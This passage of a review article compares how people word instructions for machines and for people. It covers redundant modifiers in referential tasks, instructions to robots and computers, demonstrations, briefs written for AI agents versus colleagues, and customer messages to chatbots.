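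Wu and Cai suggest that people assume language models have high fidelity and low knowledge, because the models write fluently but have a reputation for getting facts wrong. They expect this profile to become outdated quickly as models improve. High fidelity implies that people would give a language model no more descriptors than they give a native-speaking adult. This prediction depends on Wu and Cai's assumption that a single level of fidelity covers both speaking and understanding, and they acknowledge that people may expect a machine that speaks fluently to mishear.

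Fidelity serves much the same purpose as *q*, but nothing in the model quite matches *p*. Wu and Cai assume the speaker has already decided what to convey, so their equations don't cover that decision. The model can be used to choose between "the cup" and "the red cup on the table," but not to decide whether the instructor should mention the backup.

### Habit, manners and unformed wishes

People don't make this calculation every time they ask for something. Wu and Cai account for habit by giving speakers a standing preference for phrases that come easily, whoever is listening. They also add a "partner weight," which runs from 0, for someone who talks to everybody in the same way, to 1, for someone who takes full account of each partner. In their illustration, speakers give extra descriptors to a partner who understands poorly only if their partner weight is above a threshold. Two people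 could therefore agree that a machine understands poorly, but only one of them would give it more detail. This might be one reason people's ratings of a machine don't reliably predict how they talk to it.

People without AI expertise often develop prompts opportunistically and struggle to express their goals precisely, according to *Why Johnny can't prompt* (2023), as cited in *Conversations in Space* (2026). It seems, then, that they often don't carefully weigh the effort of adding a detail against its benefit.

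People may also give a machine more detail than they give a person simply because they feel less need to be tactful. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an extension of the framework in which speakers have a second aim besides being informative, which researchers have used to explain polite language. An instructor might not tell a colleague to put the mug down gently, even if there is some risk that she won't, because it would be insulting. The same instructor can say it to a robot without worrying about giving offense.

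Finally, instructors can't state a wish they haven't formed yet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the formal draft and asks for "a unique tone." The assistant asks what kind of tone, but the user doesn't know until they have seen one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. They then realize that the essay should be restrained but still revealing. No value of *c* captures this, because the user has no clause to say at the start.

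Kim and colleagues tested language models on simulated users who could express a wish only after the model had raised it or shown an example of it. When they instructed one model, Llama, to help users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its score for uncovering wishes in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Another model, Qwen, offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. A listener who is willing to ask questions makes it safer to leave out a detail the instructor knows, but these results show that asking helps much less when the instructor has yet to discover the detail. The simulation assumes that users have unformed wishes, so it can't show how common such wishes are among real users.

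## Describing objects to machines and to people

In the desk example, the instructor tells the agent to put "the blue mug" in the sink, although there is only one mug on the desk. To find out whether people add words like "blue" more often for a machine than for a person, researchers use a referential task. A participant sees several objects, one of them marked as the target, and describes the target so that a partner can pick it out. The researchers then count redundant modifiers, which are describing words the partner doesn't need to identify the target. If the target is a big blue square and the other object is a small blue square, "the big square" is enough. Adding "blue" is redundant, while "the square" could refer to either object.

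To show that people say more to a machine than to a person, researchers must also give participants a human partner, or one they believe is human.

### Why people mention color to each other

People often use redundant modifiers when they describe objects to each other. *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* (Rubio-Fernández, 2016) discusses two explanations. Adding a word may be easier for speakers than checking whether it is necessary, or the extra word may help the listener find the object. But noticing a property and putting it into words generally takes more effort than leaving it out, which suggests that speakers expect to gain something by mentioning it.

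*When more is more* gives the example of a friend at a picnic who hands over the car keys and says "it's the green Mazda." In a full parking lot, the description makes the car easier to find. If the Mazda is the only car there, the description is redundant, but the friend can't see that from the picnic.

Mentioning an object's color can help people find it even when the noun alone would identify it. Dunn and Cai cite an experiment in which people found the only star in a display faster if the description included its color. In *Aging and Social Robots*, people heard a robot give instructions such as "tap on the purple umbrella" with eight different objects in view. The color word sped them up if nothing else was purple, but a word for the object's state, such as "closed," slowed them down.

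The listeners in these studies were people, whose eyes are drawn to a color that stands out. An instructor who mentions color to help a machine find an object has to assume that the machine also searches by color.

### Three experiments with a supposed computer

Dunn and Cai compared machine and human partners in three online experiments with native English speakers in the UK. Participants played a version of the picture game from the word-matching studies, with four shapes in view at a time, and typed descriptions of 32 shapes for their partner to find.

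The researchers told some participants that their partner was another person and showed them a screen that appeared to spend 40 seconds finding one. They told the others that their partner was a computer program, which appeared to load in 7 seconds. Both kinds of partner followed a script that either always included a redundant word or never did. The table gives the share of participants' descriptions that were redundant and their ratings of the partner's competence out of 7.

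| Experiment | People analyzed | Redundant partner / non-redundant partner | "Computer" / "human" | Competence, "computer" / "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Partner types | 93 | 55.7% / 16.3% | 39.6% / 30.1% | 6.56 / 6.71 |
| 2. Partner types, using different adjectives | 91 | 59.0% / 18.4% | 39.5% / 37.8% (borderline) | 6.25 / 6.44 |
| 3. Partner speaks | 91 | 68.1% / 15.4% | No significant difference | 6.16 / 6.64 |

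In the first experiment, people were significantly more likely to include a redundant word when describing an object to a computer than to a person. The difference was 9.5 percentage points, or about three extra redundant descriptions per participant. The partner's own habit had about four times as large an effect, adding around 13 redundant descriptions per participant.

The second experiment checked whether people were just repeating words, such as writing "big triangle" after reading "big square." The partner used the adjectives orange, green, light and dark, while the participants described shapes that were red or blue and big or small. The partner's habit had about the same effect as before, so people were copying the practice of adding a word rather than the word itself. They didn't copy this practice more from computers than from humans in any of the experiments, whereas in the earlier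 studies of word matching they copied computers more.

The difference between computers and humans almost disappeared in the second experiment. Dunn and Cai's discussion still counts it as evidence that people use more redundancy with computers, but Wu and Cai count only the first experiment. (Cai is an author of both papers.)

In the third experiment, participants still typed, but the partner spoke in either a natural-sounding voice or the same voice processed to sound robotic, to make the two partners seem more different. This was the only experiment in which people rated the computer as significantly less competent. If doubts about competence lead people to add words, the effect should have been clearest here, but the partner's supposed identity made no significant difference.

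The results also depend on whether the analysis includes participants who doubted the cover story. The main analyses left out 19 doubters in the first experiment, 20 in the second and 26 in the third. With the doubters included, the computer effect vanished in the first experiment but became significant in the second.

Leaving out doubters can be justified, because someone who suspects that a "human" partner is a program may describe shapes as they would for a program. But the two groups are then no longer random. In the third experiment, 58 people remained in the computer group and only 33 in the human group. If the groups started out about equal, nearly all the doubters came from the human group, and the people who remained in it may have been unusually trusting.

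In Dunn and Cai's third experiment, people who rated a non-redundant partner as more competent used fewer redundant words with it. There was no such pattern with redundant partners. Dunn and Cai take this as a sign that people add words to help a partner they think is weaker. They may be right, but participants rated their partners after the game, so people who found the game easy might have written less and rated their partner more highly.

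In all three experiments, people used fewer redundant words as the game went on. They may have tired of typing the extra words, or decided they were unnecessary because their partner never seemed confused. By contrast, Loy and Smith found in *Speakers Align With Their Partner's Overspecification During Interaction* (2021) that people copied their partner's level of detail more over time. Dunn and Cai point out that this study didn't examine the descriptions people gave between the scored turns.

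The experiments also test, in a small way, the claim that people say too little to machines. Participants sometimes gave descriptions that fitted more than one shape, and did so about equally often whether they thought their partner was a computer or a human.

### Results that point the other way

Other researchers have found that people give computers less detailed descriptions. Bannon, Saryazdi and Chambers (2020), in *Designing Referential Descriptions for Children, Young Adults, and Computers*, had 24 students give spoken instructions to three supposed partners: a six-year-old child, another student, and a computer with speech recognition. A typical target was a Dalmatian, shown with three other objects that were either all unrelated to it or included another dog. An experimenter behind a divider controlled the responses, showing a green arrow when the partner had "understood" and a red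 question mark when the description fitted two objects.

The students gave the computer more descriptions with exactly enough information than they gave the other student. Bannon and colleagues say in their discussion that people use fewer adjectives with computers, and Dunn and Cai cite the study as showing this. But the test Bannon and colleagues report combines descriptions that had too much information with those that had too little, so the students may have given the computer fewer of either kind. When Bannon and colleagues tested the use of modifiers directly, the only difference they reported between partners was between the child and the student. The evidence is also limited, because each student gave each partner only six descriptions that were scored.

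The students used more modifiers for the child than for another student, and simpler nouns, such as "dog" instead of "Dalmatian." They seem to have been willing to add words for a listener who might struggle, but didn't treat the computer as one. Bannon and colleagues suggest that the students may have doubted that a computer would represent an object's properties as a person does, in which case "spotted" would be little help. The students may also have kept descriptions short because they expected the computer to have trouble separating words in continuous speech.

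Bannon and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment in which people over-specified more for a human partner than for a computer, but only when the partner gave no feedback.

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, counted words rather than redundant modifiers. They had 130 students imagine being stranded in the desert after a plane crash, rank 12 salvaged items by importance, and discuss the ranking by typing. All the replies the students received came from a script. Students who believed they were talking to a computer wrote 27.9 words per comment, compared with 34.9 for those who believed they were talking to a person.

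The students rated the two partners as equally expert. Shechtman and Horowitz attribute the difference in length to what they call relationship behavior, such as compliments, advice, questions and sarcasm, so the students didn't necessarily give the computer less information about the task. They made an average of 11.9 such statements to a supposed person and 2.8 to a supposed computer. Over 12 comments, the gap in length was 84 words, so the extra statements, about nine of them, would account for all of it if they averaged about nine words each. Some of them, such as advice on where to rank the water, were also about the task, but many were not. In the desk example, this would be the difference between "Could you clear my desk?" and "Clear my desk."

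Some studies have found no difference. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?*, asked 64 students to say aloud which of four identical objects was the target, for either an imaginary person or an imaginary robot. Their descriptions were about equally long for both. Only 2% of descriptions for the person and 3% for the robot located the object in two ways, as in "on my left and on your right". These rates were so low that even a large proportional difference would have been hard to detect, so the equal lengths are more informative.

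Age may also affect how people describe things to machines. In *Younger and Older Speakers' Use of Linguistic Redundancy with a Social Robot*, by Saryazdi, Nuque and Chambers, younger and older adults both gave a robot redundant descriptions, but differed in when they did so and which properties they mentioned. Because the study compared age groups, it shows that people told the robot more than the task required, but not that they told it more than they would tell a person. In a related study that Bannon and colleagues describe, younger and older adults mentioned color more than any other property, whether they were addressing an imagined younger adult, older adult or computer.

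### Explaining the conflict

One possible explanation is that people shorten what they say aloud because they worry about speech recognition, but feel free to add words when typing. This fits Bannon and colleagues' spoken descriptions and Dunn and Cai's first experiment. It doesn't fit Xiao and colleagues' speakers, who treated people and robots alike, or Shechtman and Horowitz's students, who typed less to a computer. It also can't explain why the computer effect appeared in only some of Dunn and Cai's three experiments, since participants typed in all of them. A better test would have the same people describe the same objects to one machine by voice and by keyboard.

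Different beliefs about comprehension could explain both longer and shorter descriptions. Under the rule for when a detail is worth giving, people say more to a listener that understands some of the time and little to one that understands almost nothing. The students might have thought a speech recognizer would understand almost nothing, while Dunn and Cai's participants thought a text program needed only some help. But those participants rated the computer above 6 out of 7 in every experiment, and Bannon and colleagues report no ratings of their partners. This explanation can fit almost any result, so it needs independent evidence of what people believed.

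Doubts about whether a machine can fill gaps are even less likely to explain the results, because the task leaves hardly any gaps. A literal listener that knows what a square is can find the only square in view without hearing that it is blue. If the instructor thinks the agent is literal, the useful addition to the desk request is a warning about the laptop, which a count of redundant modifiers would miss. Referential tasks mostly test how people respond to doubts about comprehension, but the claim that people say too much to literal machines is largely about gap-filling.

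The date of a study might matter too. Wu and Cai expect the effects of computer partners found in older studies to weaken with language models, but the order of the results doesn't show this. The studies from 2003, 2007 and 2020 found that people said less to computers or were less likely to over-specify for them, the 2021 study found no difference, and the only sign of people saying more came in 2025. The order may mean nothing, because the studies used different tasks. None of them told participants that their partner was a language model. Players of a repeated description game in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) rated AI partners' capability below 3 out of 5 and human partners' above 4.6, which suggests that people still don't see AI as an equal partner in this kind of task.

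The conflicting results may not need a special explanation. Dunn and Cai chose sample sizes to detect medium-sized effects, so a small effect could easily appear in one experiment and be missed in the next. Bannon and colleagues tested only 24 speakers, so their result could also be due in good part to chance. The evidence is consistent with a true difference that is close to zero and varies somewhat with the task and the machine.

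### How far people over-specify to machines

People clearly use more words than they need to identify objects for machines. In Dunn and Cai's experiments, 35% to 41% of all descriptions contained redundant words. But people do much the same when talking to other people, and the evidence that they do it more with machines is weak. It comes mainly from one of three experiments, and participants in that experiment didn't rate the computer as significantly less competent than a person. How the machine itself talks seems to matter far more, so people are likely to say "the blue mug" to a robot that always says "the blue mug".

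Dunn and Cai suggest that a system could treat an increase in redundancy as a sign that the user thinks it hasn't understood. A single redundant word would be poor evidence of this. Even in the first experiment, a redundant description was only 1.3 times as likely with a supposed computer as with a supposed person, but 3.4 times as likely with a partner who used redundant words as with one who didn't. The system would need to check whether it had been using redundant words itself before concluding that the user doubts its understanding.

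## Teaching a task to a computer, a robot or a person

An instructor can tell a robot to "clear my desk" and leave it to work out the steps, or can spell them out, as in "grip the mug, lift it." This choice changes the instruction far more than adding a redundant detail, such as the color of the only mug on the desk. If people say too much to machines they take to be literal, the effect should therefore show most clearly in how finely they break down the task.

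Granularity is also harder to study than naming. People describing a big blue square choose from a few words, but two people explaining how to search a filing cabinet may divide the job differently, forget different parts of it and use almost none of the same sentences.

### Instructions for a new clerk

People leave a lot out of procedures even when they write for each other. Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked 14 college students who knew nothing about computers to imagine they were clerks in a personnel office and type step-by-step instructions for somebody else, such as a new clerk they were training. Miller asked them to give detail, especially about how to make decisions, and required at least five steps for each task.

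The office had three files. Two listed employees by name, but the third, which held job titles and ratings, listed them by employee number. A clerk who had only a name needed to look up the number in another file first. Miller counted the necessary actions that the students left out:

| Task | Files needed | Actions omitted (14 students) |
|---|---|---|
| List photographers rated "superior" | 1 | 1 |
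| List people over 50 who earn more than $8 an hour | 2 | 1 |
| List people aged 64 or more with 20 years' experience | 2, one ordered by number | 13 |
| List people who meet either of two pairs of conditions | 3 | 54 |
| Work out everyone's pay for the last period | 1 | 17 |
| Enter a new employee's details | 3 | 16 |

The students had been reluctant to write so much and told Miller that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation. Yet in the fourth task they left out nearly four necessary actions each, often the step of finding an employee number. In the pay task, most of the steps they left out were looking up an item such as the hourly wage or multiplying the wage by the hours worked.

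These omissions may have different causes. Miller suggests that the students saw working out someone's pay as a single action that didn't need breaking down, which is a reasonable level of detail if the reader is a clerk. But they may not have noticed that they needed the employee number. Miller's data can't show whether the students failed to think of a complete solution or only failed to write one down. The difference matters for instructing machines, because an instructor who doubts that the listener will understand can spell out a step they had taken for granted, but not one they haven't thought of.

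None of the students wrote what to do if a condition was not met. Miller showed about two dozen other people, none of them programmers, a fragment of instructions for checking whether a person was over 50 and then writing the name on a list. Almost all of them knew to go on to the next person if someone was younger. When Miller asked whether the instructions implied this, they typically replied that it was what anyone would do. Shampoo labels depend on the same kind of experience, because "lather, rinse, repeat" doesn't include an instruction to stop.

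Leaving out "otherwise, go on to the next person" is much safer than leaving out the backup in the desk example. This is because anyone who has searched a list can fill in the missing step, and so can a language model that has learned from enough descriptions of people searching lists.

The students also preferred large steps. Between 85% and 96% of their checks applied to a whole file at once, as in "make a list of all employees over 50," rather than to one record at a time. Of their references to files, records and lists, 42% made sense only with information from outside the step they appeared in. For example, "the list" might mean one the clerk had made three steps earlier.

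Miller found that people and programs put conditions in different places, and illustrated this with invented instructions for packing Christmas decorations. The ordinary English version begins with an instruction to pack large red decorations, twelve to a box, and doesn't exclude broken ones until its last line. The program version checks each decoration for damage before packing it. A person will probably read all four lines of the English version before starting, but a machine that carries out each line as it arrives will already have packed the broken decorations when it reaches the last one. Both versions contain the same constraint, so counting constraints would not reveal the difference.

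Miller's students wrote only for people, so their instructions provide a baseline for how much detail people give each other. The instructions averaged 104 words and were often incomplete, even though the students had been asked for detail. Someone who gave the same instructions to a simple computer would leave out details the task requires, but would be saying no less than they would to a person.

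### The hidden mind

Beginners leave things out when they write for computers. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, describes persistent mistakes that learners make from primary school to college, whichever programming language they use. Pea suggests that these mistakes stem from a "superbug," the default assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language can intelligently interpret what the programmer wrote.

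This is the opposite of over-explaining to a machine that takes instructions literally. It also suggests that people can expect a machine to know what they mean even if it can't hold a fluent conversation, since the programming languages of 1986 couldn't hold one.

However, Pea infers students' belief in a hidden mind from their errors, and Miller's results suggest another explanation for those errors. A beginner who leaves a step out of a program might have no particular belief about the computer. They might be following a habit that works well with human readers, or might not have noticed that the step was missing.

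### Steps where a goal would have worked

Some people make the opposite mistake with robots. In an experiment by Fischer and Moratz, described in *From Communicative Strategies to Cognitive Modelling*, fifteen people typed instructions in German to a small wheeled robot with a camera on top of a long pole. An experimenter pointed to an object on the floor, and the participant had to get the robot to go there. The earlier examples of a path and a goal, "drive 1 meter ahead" and "drive up to the right cube," come from this experiment.

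The researchers had designed the robot around findings that people who can see the same objects usually direct each other by naming the goal. The robot therefore understood instructions that named a goal, but not instructions about routes. It could plan its own route and avoid obstacles. It responded to instructions by either moving or displaying the word "error."

About half the participants named the goal from the start. Most of them were computer scientists who worked on artificial intelligence. The rest, who were mostly people with little experience of computers, began by breaking the journey into pieces. When this failed, they didn't try naming the goal. They made the pieces smaller:

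1. Path: "drive 1 meter ahead," "turn 45 degrees to the right"
2. Bare movement: "start driving," "jump"
3. Machinery: "turn your rear wheels," "engine on"

The experimenter sometimes took pity on these participants and tried to steer them toward another approach, but they were reluctant to change. Only one of the 15 wondered aloud whether to describe goals or paths. He then switched to goals, but happened to phrase them in a way the robot couldn't understand either.

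Fischer and Moratz think that people rank these kinds of instruction by difficulty. On this view, a listener that can reach a goal must be able to follow a path, and one that can follow a path must know how to move. This is reasonable to believe about a person, but the participants wrongly assumed that the robot's language matched its abilities. They assumed that if it didn't understand an instruction describing a path, it couldn't follow one, and so couldn't find a goal by itself.

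As in the desk example, the finer instructions weren't longer than the coarse ones. In the original German, the fine instructions "drive 1 meter ahead" and "engine on" have four words and two, while the coarse instruction "drive to the block which is in front of you" has eight.

Breaking a task into steps gives the listener more chances to misunderstand. Suppose the simple robot in the desk example has a 95% chance of understanding each of the six commands that take the mug to the sink. It will understand all six only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If it also has a 95% chance of understanding the single command "put the mug in the sink," the six commands are the better choice only if the robot, once it understood that command, would work out the right movements less than about 77% of the time. An instructor who can watch the robot and repeat a failed command will do better. But Giraffe had no chance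 of understanding the smaller steps, so repeating them didn't help.

Fischer and Moratz's experiment had no human listener, so the evidence that participants gave the robot smaller steps than they would have given a person comes from other researchers' work on human conversation. The participants also differed in more than their knowledge of computers. The robot, Giraffe, said nothing except "error." In the 2005 comparison of a silent robot and a speaking one, people used more complex sentences with the speaking robot, so more of Fischer and Moratz's participants might have named the goal if Giraffe had talked more.

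Other robots have received instructions that were too coarse. *The impact of spoken interfaces on the design of service robots* describes recordings of people explaining routes and games as they would naturally explain them to a robot. It found that the instructions relied on high-level functions, which come naturally to people but are hard for a robot's designers to provide. *A Corpus-based Analysis of Route Instructions in Human-Robot Interaction* notes that people differ greatly in how finely they divide a route, and that they may forget to say where it ends, as in "turn left and you'll see your destination."

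The instruction in that example is fine-grained about the turn but coarse about the destination, which the robot must recognize for itself. Recognizing it may be the harder part for a machine. The speaker recognizes a building so easily that doing so may not feel like a step. If so, people who take care to give a robot small steps may still leave out the ones it most needs.

### The same robot with and without an operator

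In earlier comparisons of instructions to people and to robots, the experimenters set the task, such as explaining how to attach the parts of a tube. Bennett, Williams and colleagues worried that a fixed task might influence how people worded their instructions, so in *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots* they let participants invent their own tasks.

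Thirty-three students and university employees each sat in front of a miniature room with four lettered boxes and three colored towers. They could move the boxes and knock over the towers more or less as they liked. A learner then entered the full-size version of the room, and the participant explained how to make it match the miniature. Afterward the participant made a new arrangement and taught it to a second learner. One learner was a person and the other was a humanoid robot, and their order varied between participants.

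The researchers told about half the participants that the robot was autonomous and the others that a human was operating it. In fact, a human always operated it, wearing a suit that transferred body movements to the robot and a headset that showed the view from its cameras. All the learners said little besides "okay," "yes" and "no." The two robot conditions therefore differed mainly in whether participants believed a human was operating the robot.

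| What participants believed | Listener | Average words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is autonomous | Robot | 73 | 43 |
| Robot is autonomous | Person | 87 | 46 |
| Robot has a human operator | Robot | 205 | 182 |
| Robot has a human operator | Person | 102 | 45 |

The "autonomous" robot received the fewest words, the opposite of what would be expected if people talk more to a listener they think is less intelligent. Bennett and colleagues had expected participants to think that a human operator had normal intelligence but a clumsy robot body, and that an autonomous robot was limited in both.

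The low figure for the autonomous robot may mean very little, though. The same participants used only about 14 more words with a person, and the two groups' instructions to people also differed by about 14 words, although nobody had told the groups anything different about the human learners. The high figure for the robot with an operator, which was statistically significant, is the one that needs explaining.

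Participants may have thought the operator would understand them well but would struggle to make the robot do the right thing. Under the rule for when a detail is worth giving, it would be worth giving such a listener a lot of detail. They may have expected an autonomous robot to be less likely to understand the extra words, which would make those words less worth saying. This explanation fits the word counts but not the ratings, in which participants considered both robots worse than a person at understanding instructions, and to a similar degree.

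In the transcripts, one participant told the robot with an operator to turn right 90 degrees, go forward for a quarter of a second, turn right again, and push the box for a fifth of a second. People don't normally measure movement in fractions of a second. This participant seems to have been thinking of somebody at a control panel, and to have described how to work the controls rather than where to go in the room. When a human learner came next, the participant kept giving instructions in the same way, and asked the person to move a box toward the wall for "point-two seconds."

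A few participants like this could have produced much of the difference. The standard deviation of 182 is nearly as large as the average, which suggests that some people talked far more than others. The percentages in the results imply that this group had 16 people. If 15 had averaged 165 words and one had used 800, the group's average would have been about 205.

Participants also rated the arrangements they had taught to the robot with an operator as more complex than those they had taught to the autonomous robot (4.0 versus 2.5 on a seven-point scale). The researchers measured complexity too, from how far the boxes had moved and which towers had fallen. Controlling for this measure weakened some of the differences in word count but didn't remove them. Participants are unlikely to have chosen an easy task to suit the first learner, because they finished arranging the miniature room before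 they knew who or what would come in, but they could have guessed who or what the second learner would be before the second round.

Politeness may account for some of the difference in word count. In the group that believed the robot was autonomous, 12 of 17 participants made at least one indirect request to the person, such as "Can you move box D?", and 5 of 17 made one to the robot. In the other group, 8 of 16 made one to the person and 9 of 16 made one to the robot. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance, and the overall share of indirect requests didn't differ between listeners. Still, adding "can you" for each of the seven objects in the room would add 14 words, which equals the whole difference in word count between instructions to the autonomous robot and instructions to the person.

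Corrections also make a transcript longer, even when the participant hadn't decided in advance to give the robot more detail. One participant, for example, asked the "autonomous" robot to put box D to the right of box C, and then to move it to the other side. Because the learner acted on each request before the next one, participants could give the task in pieces and see how each piece went. Someone writing a brief that an AI agent will carry out alone can't do this.

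Bennett and colleagues counted words but not steps, so we can't tell from their averages whether people used smaller steps with either robot. The best evidence on this comes from a question about a different, imaginary task. Participants rated how likely each learner would be to understand three commands, one of which was "Arrange the blocks like this." They thought a robot was less likely than a person to understand each command, but the gap was about three times as large for this one as for either of the others. They had just watched the robot follow their instructions, and had rated its comprehension at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 6.8 for the person. They seem to have believed that a robot could understand what they said but would be much worse at working out the rest from an example. This is close to the difference between comprehension and gap-filling, although "like this" also requires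 the listener to see what the speaker is referring to.

### Showing instead of telling

People can also teach a task by demonstrating it, so they don't have to worry about whether a machine will recognize their words. Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008), in *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, asked 36 adults to sort colored cards, tie a shoe and solve a small ring puzzle, all without speaking. They did each task three times in a row, for three different learners represented by photographs: a three-year-old, an adult from an Amazonian tribe unfamiliar with Western culture, and a computer with a camera and a robotic arm.

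The researchers counted five kinds of signal to the audience: looking at the photograph, pointing, smiling, repeating an action, and deliberately doing something wrong to show what not to do. Participants gave these signals at a higher rate to the people than to the computer. Sensors on their wrists showed that they also made longer movements and stopped more abruptly for the computer, as if to mark where one movement ended and the next began.

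The results for movement are weaker than those for signals. Taken together, the differences on the five measures of movement fell just short of statistical significance. Participants made longer movements for the computer than for the adult, but not longer than for the toddler, and the difference in abruptness appeared only between the computer and the toddler. They also moved faster for the computer, although the researchers had expected them to slow down to make the action easier to follow. Herberg and colleagues suggest that people may have partly imitated how they thought a machine would move.

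People gave the three-year-old at least as many signals as the adult, and more smiles, which suggests that they didn't give the computer few signals because they thought it was generally incapable. Herberg and colleagues think the difference depended on whether the audience could understand intentions. People repeat a step to tell another person to watch it carefully, but a literal listener might conclude that it should do the step twice.

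A deliberate mistake followed by a shake of the head expresses a constraint, as "throw nothing away" does in the desk example, but without words. So in this experiment, people gave fewer constraints to the listener they probably thought was most literal. That seems to contradict the idea that people add constraints when they doubt that a machine can fill gaps. But a gesture, unlike a sentence, conveys a constraint only to someone who understands its purpose, so the participants might have given the computer plenty of prohibitions if they had been allowed to talk.

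The computer also got the shortest demonstrations, at an average of 42 seconds, compared with 47 for the adult and 52 for the toddler. So doubts about a machine don't reliably make people spend longer explaining things to it. As with the word counts for the robots, though, the shorter times don't show that people gave the machine less information about the task, because the extra seconds for people may have gone on pointing and repetition.

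The design probably made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary life. Participants demonstrated each task to all three audiences in succession, which encouraged them to think about how the audiences differed and perhaps to guess what the researchers wanted. In a pilot study without this arrangement, only two of ten measures differed between a computer and a person. People may also smile at a photograph of a face without considering what the face's owner understands. The first-time robot users who spoke loudly assumed that the robot could think like a person, but these participants had just read a description of a computer program that took in "visual information," which gave them little reason to think it understood anyone's purposes.

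Herberg and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which Killingsworth, Saylor and Levin asked adults to divide actions into units for different audiences. People used larger units for a person or a humanlike robot than for a computer with no humanlike features. The size of the units was predicted by how far people thought the audience had intentions, but not by how competent they thought it was. Dividing up an action isn't quite the same as telling someone how to do it, but the result suggests that people choose smaller steps for a machine because they doubt that it understands what the steps are for, and that making the machine seem more competent might not change this.

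## Writing instructions for language models and for colleagues

At least some experienced users brief a language model very differently from how they would brief a colleague, even though the model can discuss the purpose of a task at length. The robots and programs in the teaching experiments, by contrast, gave people little reason to think a machine understood what a task was for.

### One project, two briefs

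Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals to write instructions for the same project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers at the same institution as Petridis and colleagues, and they regularly used AI tools that work for long periods without supervision.

Each participant imagined managing a team that was about to gain a new member. They chose a project that would take a few months and spent 20 minutes on each version, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers described the AI as "competent" and said it ran on the best models of the time (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5). It could search the internet, write documents, and write and run code. Participants got no advice on how to write for either reader.

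The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words (standard deviation 220), and those for the colleague averaged 175 (standard deviation 132). Petridis and colleagues report no significance test, but even if the lengths of a person's two briefs were unrelated, the gap would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Three kinds of addition stood out in the AI briefs:

- All 16 participants prescribed outputs. One wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how novel a piece of research was, with the reasoning behind it.
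- Eight named the sources the AI should use.
- About half set rules for when the AI had to stop and report. One asked it to update a document every 24 hours with its findings, prototypes and screen recordings.

These additions are steps, constraints and checks, rather than the redundant modifiers that researchers count when people describe objects.

One researcher's project was a literature review on how technology can harm people with disabilities. The instructions for the language model and for the colleague began with the same background. The researcher then asked the colleague to search the literature, help build a classification of harms, and help draft a paper. At the end, the researcher invited the colleague to set up regular meetings about anything on their mind.

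The AI got 15 instructions under a heading telling it to follow them strictly. It had to show the user its scheme for annotating articles before going further, and wait for approval of its criteria before starting the search. Later it had to code a small sample of articles, remind the user to code the same sample, and compare the results. It then had to raise unclear cases every five to ten articles. The brief for the colleague covers the same project but leaves nearly all of these decisions to them.

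In their briefs for colleagues, participants also tried to make the project sound exciting and asked questions such as "would you be interested in...". The AI briefs often lacked both. One engineer removed the motivation from the AI's version, although Anthropic advises users to give its models reasons.

In Shechtman and Horowitz's desert-survival task, friendly remarks like these could explain why people wrote more when they thought their partner was human. Here, people made more such remarks to the colleague but wrote only half as many words in total as they did to the language model, so the two sets of instructions probably differ even more in task information than in length.

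### Why the AI got more detail

From the interviews and the briefs, Petridis and colleagues identified four beliefs about the AI.

One concern was that an AI would follow an instruction literally and miss its intent. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" might choose a sophisticated one that would be very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to realize that the project needed something simpler.

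Participants also expected the AI to pick one direction and keep going when something was ambiguous, rather than stop and ask.

A third belief was that the AI knew a great deal but might not apply the right knowledge. A designer planning a home renovation told the AI to consult the city's building and planning departments, among other sources. He left this out of his instructions for a human because he wouldn't hire someone who didn't already know to do so.

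Finally, participants saw no need to limit how much they gave the AI to read. They were willing to give it thousands of files, which they thought would overwhelm or insult a colleague.

In the rule for when a detail is worth giving, the first and third beliefs lower *p*, the chance that the AI will act rightly without being told. The second raises *L*, since an AI that doesn't stop can waste a lot of work before anyone notices a mistake. The fourth lowers *c*, the burden of giving a detail, if that includes the reader's time. So someone who thought an AI and a colleague were equally good at filling gaps could still write the AI a longer brief, because people don't mind taking up its time.

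Check-in rules can also have more than one cause. Some participants wanted them because they doubted the AI's judgment, but four said they also hoped to slow it down enough to keep up with it.

Participants didn't treat the AI as completely literal. The renovation brief ended by asking it to look into anything else it thought the designer would need to know, which requires filling gaps in the instructions. Another designer told the AI to report every day but otherwise explore as widely as it saw fit. The briefs for colleagues contained no such permission, because participants assumed a colleague would explore.

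This is the clearest evidence so far that people give a machine more detail than they would give a person. It doesn't show that they gave more than the task needed, because no AI or colleague carried out the briefs. The 15 steps of the literature review might have prevented a serious failure, made no difference, or stopped the AI from finding a better method.

Other features of the study could have widened the gap:

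- Participants wrote both versions in one sitting, which encouraged them to think about how the two readers differed. Herberg and colleagues' demonstrations had the same problem.
- The colleague could ask questions for months, so the 175 words were only the start of a conversation.
- Many participants wrote specifications for a living, and their employer covered the cost of running the AI. Petridis and colleagues suggest that less technical users with the same doubts might write informal instructions or avoid delegating at all.

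The result may also be out of date, since much stronger models have replaced the three that the researchers named. Petridis and colleagues expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as models get better at inferring what people want.

### Customers are blunter with chatbots

In customer service, people's messages to machines and to humans seem to differ in quite another way. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages customers had sent to human agents with messages they had sent to chatbots based on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a language model, rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for messages to humans than for messages to chatbots.

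| Quality | Messages to humans, relative to chatbots | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | +5.3% | Yes |
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% | Yes |
| Range of vocabulary | +1.4% | Yes |
| Informativeness | −0.5% | No |
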